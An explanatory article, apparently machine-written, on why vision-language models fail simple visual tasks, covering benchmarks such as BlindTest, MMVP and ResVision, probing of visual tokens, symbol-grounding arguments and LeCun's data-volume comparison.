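# Whether Multimodal and Embodied Training Will Close AI's Perception Gaps

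## Perception gaps in AI models and the proposed remedies

Vision-language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, take images and text as input and answer in text. They earn high marks on exams that take people years of study, but make errors on picture puzzles that young children manage. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% on MMMU, a test of some 11,500 college-level questions from 30 disciplines. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview a drawing in which winding lines led from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and asked which item went in which bin. The cup's line ended at the blue bin and the apple core's at the green one, but the model swapped the two because it had switched from one line to another at a crossing.

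Models have improved since then, though unevenly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. *Seeing the Invisible* (2026) reports the same model's results on questions about radio signals in spaces with walls. Astra read and predicted signal strength correctly about nine times in ten. It was correct 76.5% of the time on whether a direct path or a path by way of one wall existed, a yes-or-no question that a guess gets right half the time.

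### What counts as a perception-rooted gap

A perception-rooted gap is a task that people do easily by seeing, hearing or handling things, but that a model fails because it does not get or use the sensory information. That cause is hard to establish, since a model can get a picture puzzle wrong for other reasons.

*Lost in the Grid* (2026) isolates the cause of failures by presenting the same puzzles, which involve moving a player around a walled board, as both text and images. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, located things on the board with 83.3% accuracy from text and 23.3% from images. Only the input format differed, so the drop is a perception failure. Several other open models could not predict the result of a single move even from text (20% to 30% correct, where chance is 20%), so better perception would not help them. The commercial models, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored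 above 86% on every intermediate step with either kind of input but still failed full puzzles, so their failure was in planning. Measuring only whether a model solves the full puzzle would not distinguish these causes.

Researchers also classify errors after the fact, which is weaker evidence because someone has to decide what each error was. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models on 522 tasks. It attributes 53% to visual perception, 41% to inference about things the image implies but doesn't show, such as a hidden quantity, and 5% to abstract reasoning. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason, which suggests a shared cause rather than the quirks of one developer's models.

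The definition also excludes failures that merely happen in a physical setting. *HumanCLAW* (2026) describes a test in which vision-language models steer a body to find a target, walk to it and use it. For GPT-5.5, the target came into view in 63.2% of episodes, and the model acknowledged it in 55.1%. That eight-point difference is a perceptual loss, but it is too small to explain why no model solved the benchmark. *HumanCLAW* concludes that perception matters but is not the bottleneck.

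### How a vision-language model handles an image

The drawing of the bins goes through several conversions before it reaches a language model, and a line can get lost in each one.

Software first resizes the picture to fit a size limit and cuts it into patches, small squares often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. The network's first layer, the patch projection, multiplies each patch's pixel values by learned weights to produce a vector, a list of numbers.

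These vectors then pass through the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into vectors. It is usually a transformer, the same kind of network that language models use. In each layer, the vector for one patch takes in information from the others, so the vector for a patch with a short piece of line in it can come to include information about where the line continues. The output vectors therefore depend on context and don't simply record the pixels.

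A further step, often called the projector, merges neighbouring vectors and maps them to the format that the language model uses for words. The results are visual tokens, each standing for a small patch of the image. The AllSpark Team (2026), in *ResVision*, gives their approximate number for an image of $W$ by $H$ pixels after enlargement by a factor $s$:

$$N(s) \approx \frac{s^2 W H}{p^2}$$

Here $p$ is the side, in pixels, of the square that one token covers. If $p$ is 32, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels yields 1,024 visual tokens. When two thin lines cross inside one square, part of a single vector has to encode both lines and where each one goes. Enlarging the picture spreads the crossing over more tokens, but doubling the width and height quadruples both the number of tokens and the computation, so developers cap the token count.

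Finally, the language model receives the visual tokens, along with their positions in the image, in the same sequence as the words of the question. It writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step an operation called attention determines how much each earlier item in the sequence influences the next token. In the basic arrangement, the picture enters only once, as a fixed sequence of tokens (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers*). Some systems add a tool that lets the model crop a region, enlarge it and receive the crop as a new image.

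Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, developers fit a network to a very large body of data with a general objective, such as predicting the next word. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. Developers commonly pretrain the vision encoder and the language model separately. *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara et al., 2026), a white paper by 21 researchers, gives CLIP as the typical example of pretraining for vision. CLIP's objective is to place an image and its caption close together in a shared vector space. Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the contributors, remarks that most multimodal models are really single-modality models with adaptors added afterwards.

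### Four explanations and their predictions

The missing-data explanation is the simplest. People write about what they find worth telling one another, which leaves out much of the physical world. Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu, in the same white paper, mention how a particular stroller folds and how dough responds to a rolling pin. Captions also omit such details, since hardly anyone writes down which of two lines passes over the other. How far text alone can take a model is an old dispute about grounding, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. If missing data are the whole problem, developers can keep their architectures and objectives, and the gaps should shrink as they add images, video, sound and robot recordings. If the gaps remained after a large increase in varied data of this kind, that would count against the explanation. Zhuang Liu of Princeton University warns that adding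 repetitive video does not broaden visual experience, so a null result from a narrow collection would be weak evidence.

According to the lost-detail explanation, the picture contained the information but the encoder dropped it. One possible reason is limited capacity. Experiments on five model families in *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) show that fine detail is permanently lost when an image exceeds the model's token budget and the software shrinks it. Another possible reason is the training objective. Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind gives the example of a classifier that answers "elephant" whenever a grey, leathery texture appears. This shortcut gets a perfect score, so nothing in the training pushes the network to represent the animal's shape. Similarly, an encoder trained only to match pictures to captions can succeed without representing the route of a line.

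Researchers can test this explanation with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's frozen internal vectors to test what information they hold. If the encoder has dropped the detail, a probe on the visual tokens should fail to recover it, enlarging the picture should help without new training, and more data under the old objective should help little.

The readout explanation places the fault one step later, in the language model, which fails to extract an answer that the visual tokens hold. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Genpei Zhang (2026) tested six models by blurring the part of the image that mattered to the question. On the samples where the blur barely changed a model's output, a probe on the encoder still told blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the model's preferred next word changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. This is limited evidence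 for the explanation, because Zhang selected those samples for their insensitivity, which builds in a low rate of change, and detecting blur does not show that the visual tokens hold the answer. A counting test by the AllSpark Team gives more direct evidence because it probed for the answer itself. The probe recovered the exact number of objects in a strip from the visual tokens in every test case, but the language model miscounted the crowded strips. That test used only one model and artificial images.

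If readout is the problem, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the language model should close gaps even with the encoder frozen, and a better encoder should not close them. Chen and colleagues favour a related view, that information is lost when a model has to put shapes and routes into words. If so, a model that answers by drawing should do better. Their trial with three image generators did not support this on mazes or connecting lines, where all three scored zero. It did not refute the idea either, because image generators differ from vision-language models in much more than the form of the answer.

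According to the action explanation, perception depends on acting and registering what changes. People trace a line by moving their gaze along it, and each glance depends on the last. Yilun Du of Harvard University cites a classic experiment by Held and Hein on pairs of kittens that received closely matched visual input. Only the kittens whose own movements controlled that input developed normal visually guided behaviour. The strong form of the explanation predicts that no amount of passively recorded video will close the gaps, and that a learner needs a body, or at least a simulated one, during training. A weaker form requires only that the model can return to the image while it reasons. Zhang and colleagues observe that a fixed token sequence need not prevent this, because attention can move among the tokens as the model reasons, so whether models do it has to be tested.

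Crop-and-zoom tools often raise scores, but these gains alone do not favour the action explanation. A crop adds nothing to the scene but gives the chosen region more visual tokens, so the lost-detail explanation predicts the gain just as well. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare a model's performance on crops it chooses with its performance on equally sharp images it is given. All four explanations could also be right, each for different tasks.

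### Who holds which position

Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blames AI's perception gaps on both the training data and the training objective. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, for which he raised about a billion dollars (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In September 2026 he told a Paris audience that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). In Seoul the next month, he said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car fully drives itself, though teenagers learn to drive in hours (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He holds that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, but he does not propose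 simply training the existing kind of model on video. AMI Labs builds world models, which predict how a scene will change, in some uses given an action. It trains them by latent prediction, in which the model predicts learned features of the missing part of a scene rather than its pixels. LeCun's examples of robots and cars show that a gap exists, but not which stage of a vision-language model fails, and his company's prospects depend on his diagnosis.

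Geirhos is also interested in video but disagrees about the objective. He wants to train video models the way language models are trained, at large scale and with a generative objective. He argues that a model that has to generate a whole scene cannot rely on texture alone, because it must also get shape, lighting and shadow right. He reports that Veo 3, a Google video generator, can segment objects and solve some mazes without training on those tasks. Wu and Wu respond that a convincing video of a falling cup shows that the model has learned what falling cups look like, but not whether it represents mass or friction. Liu, who believes in scaling, thinks that some forms of visual intelligence may need 1,000 or even 10,000 times the effective computation of language pretraining.

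Laboratories that scale general multimodal models argue mostly from results. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with five other general systems on 55 benchmarks. Astra approached or reached the available reference levels on several tasks, but larger gaps remained in exact geometry, faithful reconstruction and consistency over time. General models have therefore improved a good deal without the redesign that LeCun calls for. The scores do not show whether the gains came from richer data, a better encoder or more reinforcement learning. Some of Astra's strongest abilities are much weaker in its rivals, so the gains do not seem to be automatic for every large model.

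Robotics researchers mostly want data from bodies, but they differ on what kind. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert of Carnegie Mellon notes that a chatbot cannot pick up a coffee mug, which involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. Ramanan would pretrain on raw streams from several senses at once, including touch and the sense of one's own posture, and observes that most walking robots already run without any vision. He also bets that generative models will make it unnecessary to learn features separately, as LeCun's approach and others do. Other groups collect egocentric video, filmed from the head or chest of a person doing something, or teleoperation data, which are recordings of robots steered by people that include the exact commands. Beyond more recordings,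 Du wants robots that choose their own viewpoints, push and lift things to learn about them, and keep revising their models after deployment.

The remedy that needs the fewest resources leaves the model's weights unchanged. The AllSpark Team rescales each image according to how much fine structure it contains, and gives the model the full image with every crop for context. Across four models and 29 benchmarks, which cover mathematics and medical knowledge as well as visual perception, this cut the average error rate from about 28% to about 24%.

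## What models learn about the world from text alone, and what pictures add

The missing-data explanation rests on a claim older than language models, that words alone cannot give a learner their meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more unknown characters. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages from little more than this, but they already spoke another language and knew the kind of world the texts described. Harnad thought the task impossible for a learner with no first language, and he took that to be the position of a computer that only manipulates symbols.

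His solution was to connect a base of elementary words to the senses through two kinds of representation. Iconic representations are copies of what reaches the senses, such as the many shapes that horses cast on the retina, and they let a person judge whether two views are the same or different. Categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish horses from things that could be mistaken for them, and they let a person identify a horse. Once a learner's basic words are connected to the senses, it can learn many others from descriptions, without having sensed the things they refer to. Somebody who knows "horse" and "stripes" in this way, and has read that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight.

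Harnad also warned against building the symbol system first and attaching sensors afterwards, because he thought picking out the things words refer to was most of the problem. Developers do something similar when they join a separately trained vision encoder to a language model. The comparison is loose because Harnad was criticising programs that follow explicit rules over symbols, and he expected neural networks to be good at learning the categories that words name.

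### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intents that people express with them:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation $M$ between the set $E$ of expressions and the set $I$ of communicative intents. Each pair $(e, i)$ in $M$ matches something a person can say with something they can mean by it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, and understanding means getting from $e$ to $i$. A model trained only to predict text gets many examples of $e$ and none of $i$. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation, however much text it gets.

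Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and poses as one of them. Small talk goes well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only return the sort of praise that followed similar messages, because it has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with an object. When a bear later attacks her and she asks what weapon she could make from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

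Bender and Koller's argument is partly a prediction about behaviour, and that prediction has not held up well. They reasoned that people constantly have new things to say, so a system without meaning would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies. When they asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, what someone chased by a bear should do with only some sticks, its answer was useless. Models now solve unpublished research-level mathematics problems, which they could not do from a stock of remembered replies.

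The other part of the claim is about what the training data contain, and no test score can settle it. If nothing in training links "coconut" to coconuts, the model has not learned what the word means in Bender and Koller's sense, however well it uses the word. Today's commercial models are a poor test of this claim because they have learned from more than raw text. Bender and Koller accept that some data go beyond form, such as sentence pairs labelled to show that one follows from the other, or programs with tests of their output. Developers also train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and those judgements draw on experience of the world.

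Bender and Koller also imagine a model that trains on English text and, separately, on a very large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. If someone showed it a photograph and asked how many dogs were jumping, it would have no basis for an answer, because nothing in its training linked the word "dog" to any part of an image. On their account, pictures help with meaning only to the extent that training connects them to words.

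### LeCun's comparison of a child's eyes with the internet

LeCun's argument for sensory data is about quantity. He set out the sum in a 2024 interview, for which the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* gives the figures. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

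On the other side are roughly $10^{13}$ tokens of public text, at two bytes each:

$$10^{13} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 2 \times 10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

The child has received more than 50 times as much data as the text contains, although a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through the text. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) calculates the child's 20 megabytes per second from two eyes with a million nerve fibres each, and ten bytes per second for each fibre.

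The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, cites an estimate of 8.75 megabits per second for each eye, or about two megabytes per second for both. With that figure, the child's total falls to about $10^{14}$ bytes and the ratio to about six. Dina reports that in July 2026 LeCun put all the text on the internet at about $10^{14}$ bytes, or 400,000 years of reading, and a four-year-old's visual input at about the same. Two years earlier, he had claimed that the child took in fifty times as much data. The number of bytes a child takes in over four years is still striking, but it no longer shows that text is the smaller source.

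A more serious objection is that bytes do not measure information. At LeCun's 2024 rate, an hour spent looking at a blank ceiling supplies 72 gigabytes, the same as an hour in a busy kitchen. Text is much denser. At two bytes per token, a word takes up less than three bytes on average, yet it may report something that took a person years to find out. When the interviewer Lex Fridman suggested this, LeCun replied that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive, and that people learn most of what they know by dealing with the physical world. That may well be true, but the byte count is not evidence of what text leaves out.

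Video is also highly redundant, since each frame mostly repeats the one before. In the version Le lists, LeCun grants this and treats it as an advantage. A model that learns by predicting hidden parts of its data can only learn if some parts predict others, and in video they do. This is a good reason to think video can teach a model something, but it does not make the ratio a good measure of how much, because the hundredth walk down the same street adds as many bytes as the first and teaches far less. LeCun also says in the interview that no model could predict the texture of a carpet the camera has not reached, and that a useful model needs to represent only what matters for planning. Much of his total is therefore detail that his own method is meant to ignore.

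People blind from birth are the best natural test of the argument that understanding depends on the volume of data through the optic nerve. If it were right, they should lack most of what a sighted four-year-old knows. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts, and responded to them, much as sighted people did. Nobody can feel or hear a colour, so a person with no sight at all must have learned this from other people's talk. The comparison with language models is limited, because much of this research used only colour words or only names of objects. Blind people can also learn through their other senses, such as by holding a cup to learn its shape.

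The small amount of language children are exposed to supports a weaker version of LeCun's claim. Frank (2023) puts the lower bound at about six million words by the age of five, and LeCun's text corpus is about a million times larger. According to Frank, a child with so little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, whereas language models trained on human-sized amounts of text produce incoherent continuations at best. Children must therefore have something besides words, which could be sight but could also be interaction with people. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which infants learning English picked up distinctions between Mandarin speech sounds from a person who was with them, but not from television or radio.

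Connecting words with things may not take much visual data either. Scientific American describes a basic model that learned to match words to images from 61 hours of video and sound recorded from a child's point of view, about 0.4% of the waking hours in LeCun's calculation.

### Where models and people agree about words

Xu and colleagues measured which parts of word meaning a model can learn from text. They gave four models the same rating tasks that psychologists had given to people. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on qualities not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, or how easy it is to imagine. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, and through actions with each of five parts of the body. For example, they rated how much they experience "flower" by smelling. Xu and colleagues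 used 4,442 words for the sense and action ratings.

The models at first replied that they could not experience anything because they had no body, so the researchers asked instead to what extent humans experience the thing. The ratings therefore measure how well a model predicts what people report, which it might do from reading alone.

People also disagree with one another about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of qualities on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

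| Model | Training data | Non-sensory qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In every model, agreement was highest for the non-sensory qualities. A second analysis compared how the ratings group words, for instance whether "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses", and gave a similar result. In the OpenAI models, agreement was lowest for actions, while in the Google models it was about equally low for the senses and actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that agreement on actions may be weak because people seldom describe their movements in words or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

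The researchers then tested whether training on images had helped. If it had, GPT-4 should have improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities linked most closely to sight in people's ratings, and it did. The strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. GPT-4's correlation with average human ratings of concreteness was 0.93, compared with 0.71 for GPT-3.5, while for emotional arousal both models scored 0.64. Ratings for touch also improved. Xu and colleagues think visual training may carry over to related senses, since people can tell something about how an object would feel by looking at it.

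This is weak evidence that pictures caused the gains, since the two models in each pair differ in much more than image data and their developers disclose little about how they trained them. GPT-4 also nearly closed the gap on taste, where its agreement with individual people fell only 0.05 standard deviations short of human agreement, against 2.79 for GPT-3.5. This suggests another cause, because photographs do not record flavour and people's taste ratings have almost no correlation with their sight ratings (0.01). The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, and it performed about as well as GPT-4. They present this as support for their general finding, but it also suggests that a better text model can make most of the same gains without pictures.

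### Starting a language model's words from pictures

Bylinina (2026) ran a cleaner experiment with a small model in *Augustinian BabyLM*, changing only the pictures. The title refers to BabyLM, a research competition for language models trained on roughly as much language as a child receives, and to St Augustine, who wrote that he learned words as a child when his elders named things and he grasped what they meant.

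A language model normally starts training with a random vector for each word or word fragment. Bylinina replaced many of these with visual vectors. She ran about 563,000 labelled image regions through a vision encoder and averaged the results for each word, so that the vector for "banana" started as an average of the encoder's outputs for pictured bananas. The encoders had learned from images without captions, so they added no knowledge of language. The model then trained only on text, going through about ten million words ten times. Bylinina compared it with a model that differed only in having random starting vectors, and she made nine such comparisons, one for each combination of three encoders and three vocabulary sizes.

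Among the standard tests that involve no further training, only COMPS showed improvement in all nine comparisons. Its items pair a true sentence about a thing's properties with a false one, and the model should assign the true one a higher probability. The average gain was 1.3 percentage points, but it was 3.65 points on items with an invented concept, and there was no gain on items with distracting material. Scores on grammar and basic world knowledge rose in some comparisons and fell in others, and the models got slightly worse at keeping track of things through a passage. Scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks for which the model receives extra training, also improved in all nine comparisons, by about one point, but Bylinina did not investigate why.

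On the world-knowledge test, scores improved in eight of the nine comparisons for questions about quantities, but in only one for questions about spatial relations. This is probably because the method averages thousands of cropped image regions, which keeps some information about what bananas look like but none about where they were or what was next to them.

Bylinina then built a larger test of visible properties, with 7,416 items on colour, material, size and shape. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to a cucumber being green than to a dune being green. She trained the models three times from different random starting points, and the one with visual vectors scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher each time. The gain was largest for colour.

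It is unclear whether the pictures of particular words produced this advantage, because the words with pictures were mostly common ones. When Bylinina adjusted for how often words occur, pairs of nouns with and without pictures gained about equally (1.2 and 1.0 points). She also generated images for 1,155 rarer words, but the resulting vectors were too similar to one another for a useful test. The pictures did have a lasting effect, however. By the end of training, each word's vector had moved almost completely away from its visual starting point, but the arrangement of the words relative to one another still partly matched the visual one, with a correlation of 0.31, against 0.10 in the model trained only on text. The pictures even made words such as "the" and "every" slightly easier to predict, though no benchmark showed any benefit.

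These gains are small, even though the setting favours them. Ten million words contain few sentences about the colour of a dune, but the trillions of words used to train a commercial model contain many, so pictures probably matter less for such a model. Earlier BabyLM entries trained on both images and text mostly failed to beat the competition's baselines, and some got worse at language because captions are poor examples of it.

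### Why better concepts do not mean better sight

In both studies, pictures helped most clearly with visual properties, such as colour and how easy a thing is to imagine. Models also learn a good part of this from text, and larger models seem to learn more of it that way. Where pictures help, they may mainly let a model learn the same facts from less text.

These results don't show that any model sees better. Bylinina's model is the clearest case, because it cannot take images as input. Pictures influenced its starting vectors, and it became somewhat better at judging sentences about yellow bananas, but it still cannot process a picture of one. Similarly, someone blind from birth can know that bananas turn from green to yellow as they ripen and still be unable to see whether the one on the table is ripe.

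Harnad's account explains why identification and discrimination are separate abilities. To identify a horse, a system has to ignore most of what distinguishes one horse from another, including the angle of view and the exact outline, but it needs those details to tell two views of a horse apart. People can also tell two unfamiliar objects apart without a name for either, which is why Harnad treats discrimination as independent of identification. Training that improves a model's categories therefore does not specifically reward preserving fine detail, and may lead the model to discard more of it.

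Better concepts would not have helped Gemini 3 Pro Preview with the crossing lines in *BabyVision*, because general knowledge about lines can't supply the path of a line in a particular drawing. A richer concept of a wall would also have done little for the small Qwen model in *Lost in the Grid*, which already located most things on the board correctly from text. To find out whether more visual training closes such gaps, researchers have to give a model an image and trace which details reach the language model, as the experiments on low-level vision do.

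## BlindTest and ResVision: where visual detail is lost inside a model

A model can miss a visual detail because the detail never reaches the visual tokens (an encoding failure), as the lost-detail explanation predicts, or because the language model does not use what the tokens hold (a readout failure), as the readout explanation predicts. Both failures lead to the same wrong answer, so researchers have to examine the model's intermediate vectors to tell them apart.

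### BlindTest, a benchmark of simple shapes

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave simple drawings to four leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their benchmark, BlindTest, has seven tasks that need almost no knowledge of the world and that they believe a five-year-old could do. One task is counting overlapping shapes, with separate versions for circles and pentagons.

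| Task | Average of the four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often two lines cross (0, 1 or 2) | 56.8% | 75.4% | 33.3% |
| Decide whether two circles touch or overlap | 86.7% | 90.8% | 50.0% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 79.4% | 87.9% | 5.8% |
| Count overlapping circles | 39.4% | 66.5% | 20.0% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 31.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
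| Count squares nested inside one another | 75.0% | 92.1% | 25.0% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 47.4% | 74.3% | 4.6% |
| Count single-coloured paths between two stations on a map | 48.9% | 58.2% | 33.3% |

The four models averaged 58.07%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 77.84%, and the researchers expected people to score 100%.

Some of the errors had little to do with sight. Every model counted five overlapping circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but accuracy fell sharply at six for all of them except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a larger group, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the five rings of the Olympic logo. Other errors look more visual. When a gap of one-twentieth of a diameter separated two circles, GPT-4o was correct only 18% of the time, usually reporting contact that wasn't there. For the smallest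 circles in the smallest images, that gap was less than three pixels wide.

The researchers then moved the shapes apart without changing the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 2% on overlapping pentagons and 93% on well-separated ones. Adding three spaces between the letters of a word raised its score on the circled letter from 72% to 92%. The models had therefore understood the questions. But the result does not distinguish between the two kinds of failure, because wider gaps put neighbouring shapes into different visual tokens, which would help both an encoder that blurs fine detail and a language model that confuses adjacent tokens.

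### What the probes found in the encoder

To separate them, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues used linear probes on two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5 (4.2 billion). They averaged the encoder's patch vectors for each drawing into one vector, then trained linear classifiers on these vectors, using 8,880 drawings of circles and 4,410 of crossing lines. On new drawings, the classifiers were at least 99.47% accurate before the projector and at least 99.58% accurate after it. The complete models scored between 33% and 84% on the same two tasks. The vectors that the language model received contained the answer, so these are readout failures.

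The size of the language model also mattered. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision has the same encoder as the 0.5-billion version, but it was much better at naming the circled letter and at counting shapes.

This evidence covers only two of the seven tasks, and neither of the probed models is among the four in the table. The researchers reason that if small models keep the information, larger commercial ones probably do too, which is plausible but untested. Each probe also had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples of a single question. When the researchers trained a probe only on circles that were clearly apart or clearly overlapping, it did poorly on close cases. Similarly, a language model that has rarely had to judge near-contact may have the information but not have learned which part of the vector to use.

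### The MMVP finding about CLIP

MMVP, another benchmark from 2024, led to a different diagnosis, that the problem starts in the encoder, before the language model is involved. Shengbang Tong and colleagues, including LeCun and Zhuang Liu, found that CLIP encoders can give nearly the same vector to two images that a person would easily tell apart. This is to be expected in an encoder that learned only by matching pictures to captions. One MMVP question, which *ResVision* reproduces, asks whether a butterfly's wings are closer to open or closed.

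This finding and BlindTest's can both be true, even though one of the models probed in BlindTest had a CLIP encoder and the probe still recovered the answer almost every time. Two vectors can lie very close together and still differ in a consistent direction, which a trained classifier can pick up. The difference has little effect on the vectors, but a successful probe shows that some trace of it survives. The language model has to pick out that faint trace from everything else the vectors contain. The images also differ, and a probe that works for two circles on a white canvas might fail on photographs of butterflies.

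### How fine detail fades inside one token

In *ResVision*, a paper dated 18 November 2026 and released before peer review, the AllSpark Team looks for both kinds of failure in a single model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model's encoder cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, runs them through 27 transformer layers and merges each block of four into one visual token covering 32 by 32 pixels. The team also uses the diagnostics to justify a remedy it designed.

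The team first asked how much of a 32-by-32 square a linear decoder could rebuild from the square's vector. It trained the decoder on 2,560 squares, tested it on 512 others, and scored coarse and fine patterns separately:

$$R^2(f) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k} |\hat{X}(k) - X(k)|^2}{\sum_{k} |X(k)|^2}$$

Here $X$ is the pattern in the original square, $\hat{X}$ is the rebuilt version, and the sums cover every component $k$ with fineness $f$, measured in light-dark cycles per token. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy no better than leaving that pattern out scores 0.

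| Where the team read the vector | Overall brightness | 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 4 cycles | 8 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the patch projection | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.922 |
| After the merging step alone | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.902 | 0.847 | 0.726 |
| After the full encoder | 0.989 | 0.355 | 0.210 | 0.137 | below 0 |

The patch projection keeps almost all the detail, and merging four patches loses fairly little. Most of the loss therefore seems to occur in the transformer layers. A linear decoder cannot recover detail that the encoder stores in a more complicated form, so the true loss may be smaller than the measured loss.

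A related test swapped the light and dark stripes of a pattern and measured the cosine distance between the vectors for the two versions, which runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for opposite ones. With stripes eight pixels wide, the distance was 1.42 after the patch projection and 0.07 at the end of the encoder. This resembles the MMVP finding on a very small scale, since a person can see the difference but the encoder gives the two patterns almost the same vector.

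The third test added a small square to one region of a *BabyVision* image. The final vector changed by more than the normal differences between parts of the image only when the square was at least four pixels wide. *ResVision* takes this as a sign that small features are hard to register. The measurements also allow a milder reading, that the encoder responded to a two-pixel square but by less than those normal differences. That square moved the patch projection by only 0.01 but the final vector by 0.21. The test used only one image.

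### A worked example of the token budget

The formula for the number of visual tokens, $N(s) \approx s^2WH/p^2$, shows how much it costs to make a narrow gap visible. Take an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels at its original size, with 32 pixels per token side:

$$N(1) \approx \frac{1^2 \times 1000 \times 1000}{32^2} \approx 977$$

A gap two pixels wide covers 2/32 of a token's width, or about 6%. If it is a break in a line that is itself two pixels thick, it takes up 4 of the token's 1,024 pixels, or 0.4%. The same vector also has to describe whatever else is in that square. Doubling the scale gives:

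$$N(2) \approx \frac{2^2 \times 1000 \times 1000}{32^2} \approx 3{,}906$$

The gap is now four pixels wide, or 12.5% of a token's width, which is about the size at which the added square began to stand out. Doubling the scale again would take 15,625 tokens. The AllSpark Team allows at most 4,608 per image, so this picture can be enlarged only about 2.2 times.

Because larger images use more tokens, the first part of the team's remedy chooses a scale for each image. It measures how fine the detail is in the busiest quarter of the image, then enlarges the image until that detail falls to 0.77 cycles per token, above which linear recovery broke down in the tests. The scale is $s = pf/0.77$, where $f$ is the fineness in cycles per pixel. For stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, $f$ is 0.05, so the scale is about 2.1 and the example image needs about 4,200 tokens. A smooth photograph of the same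 size needs far fewer.

### Objects that the tokens hold but the model cannot count

The team's counting test also shows how crowded a strip has to be before the language model fails to read the count from its visual tokens. The team drew strips of 320 by 64 pixels, each ten token positions wide, and placed between 6 and 20 objects on each. For each of seven counts, it made 60 strips, trained a linear classifier on the visual tokens of 45 and tested it on the other 15. The classifier recovered every count. On the same test strips, the language model was 93.3% to 100% accurate when there were fewer objects than token positions. With ten objects, one per position, its accuracy dropped to 26.7%, and with more than ten it was zero.

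The language model's attention gives a clue to the cause. When the strip was dense with objects, attention reached the right edge before the model had counted them all.

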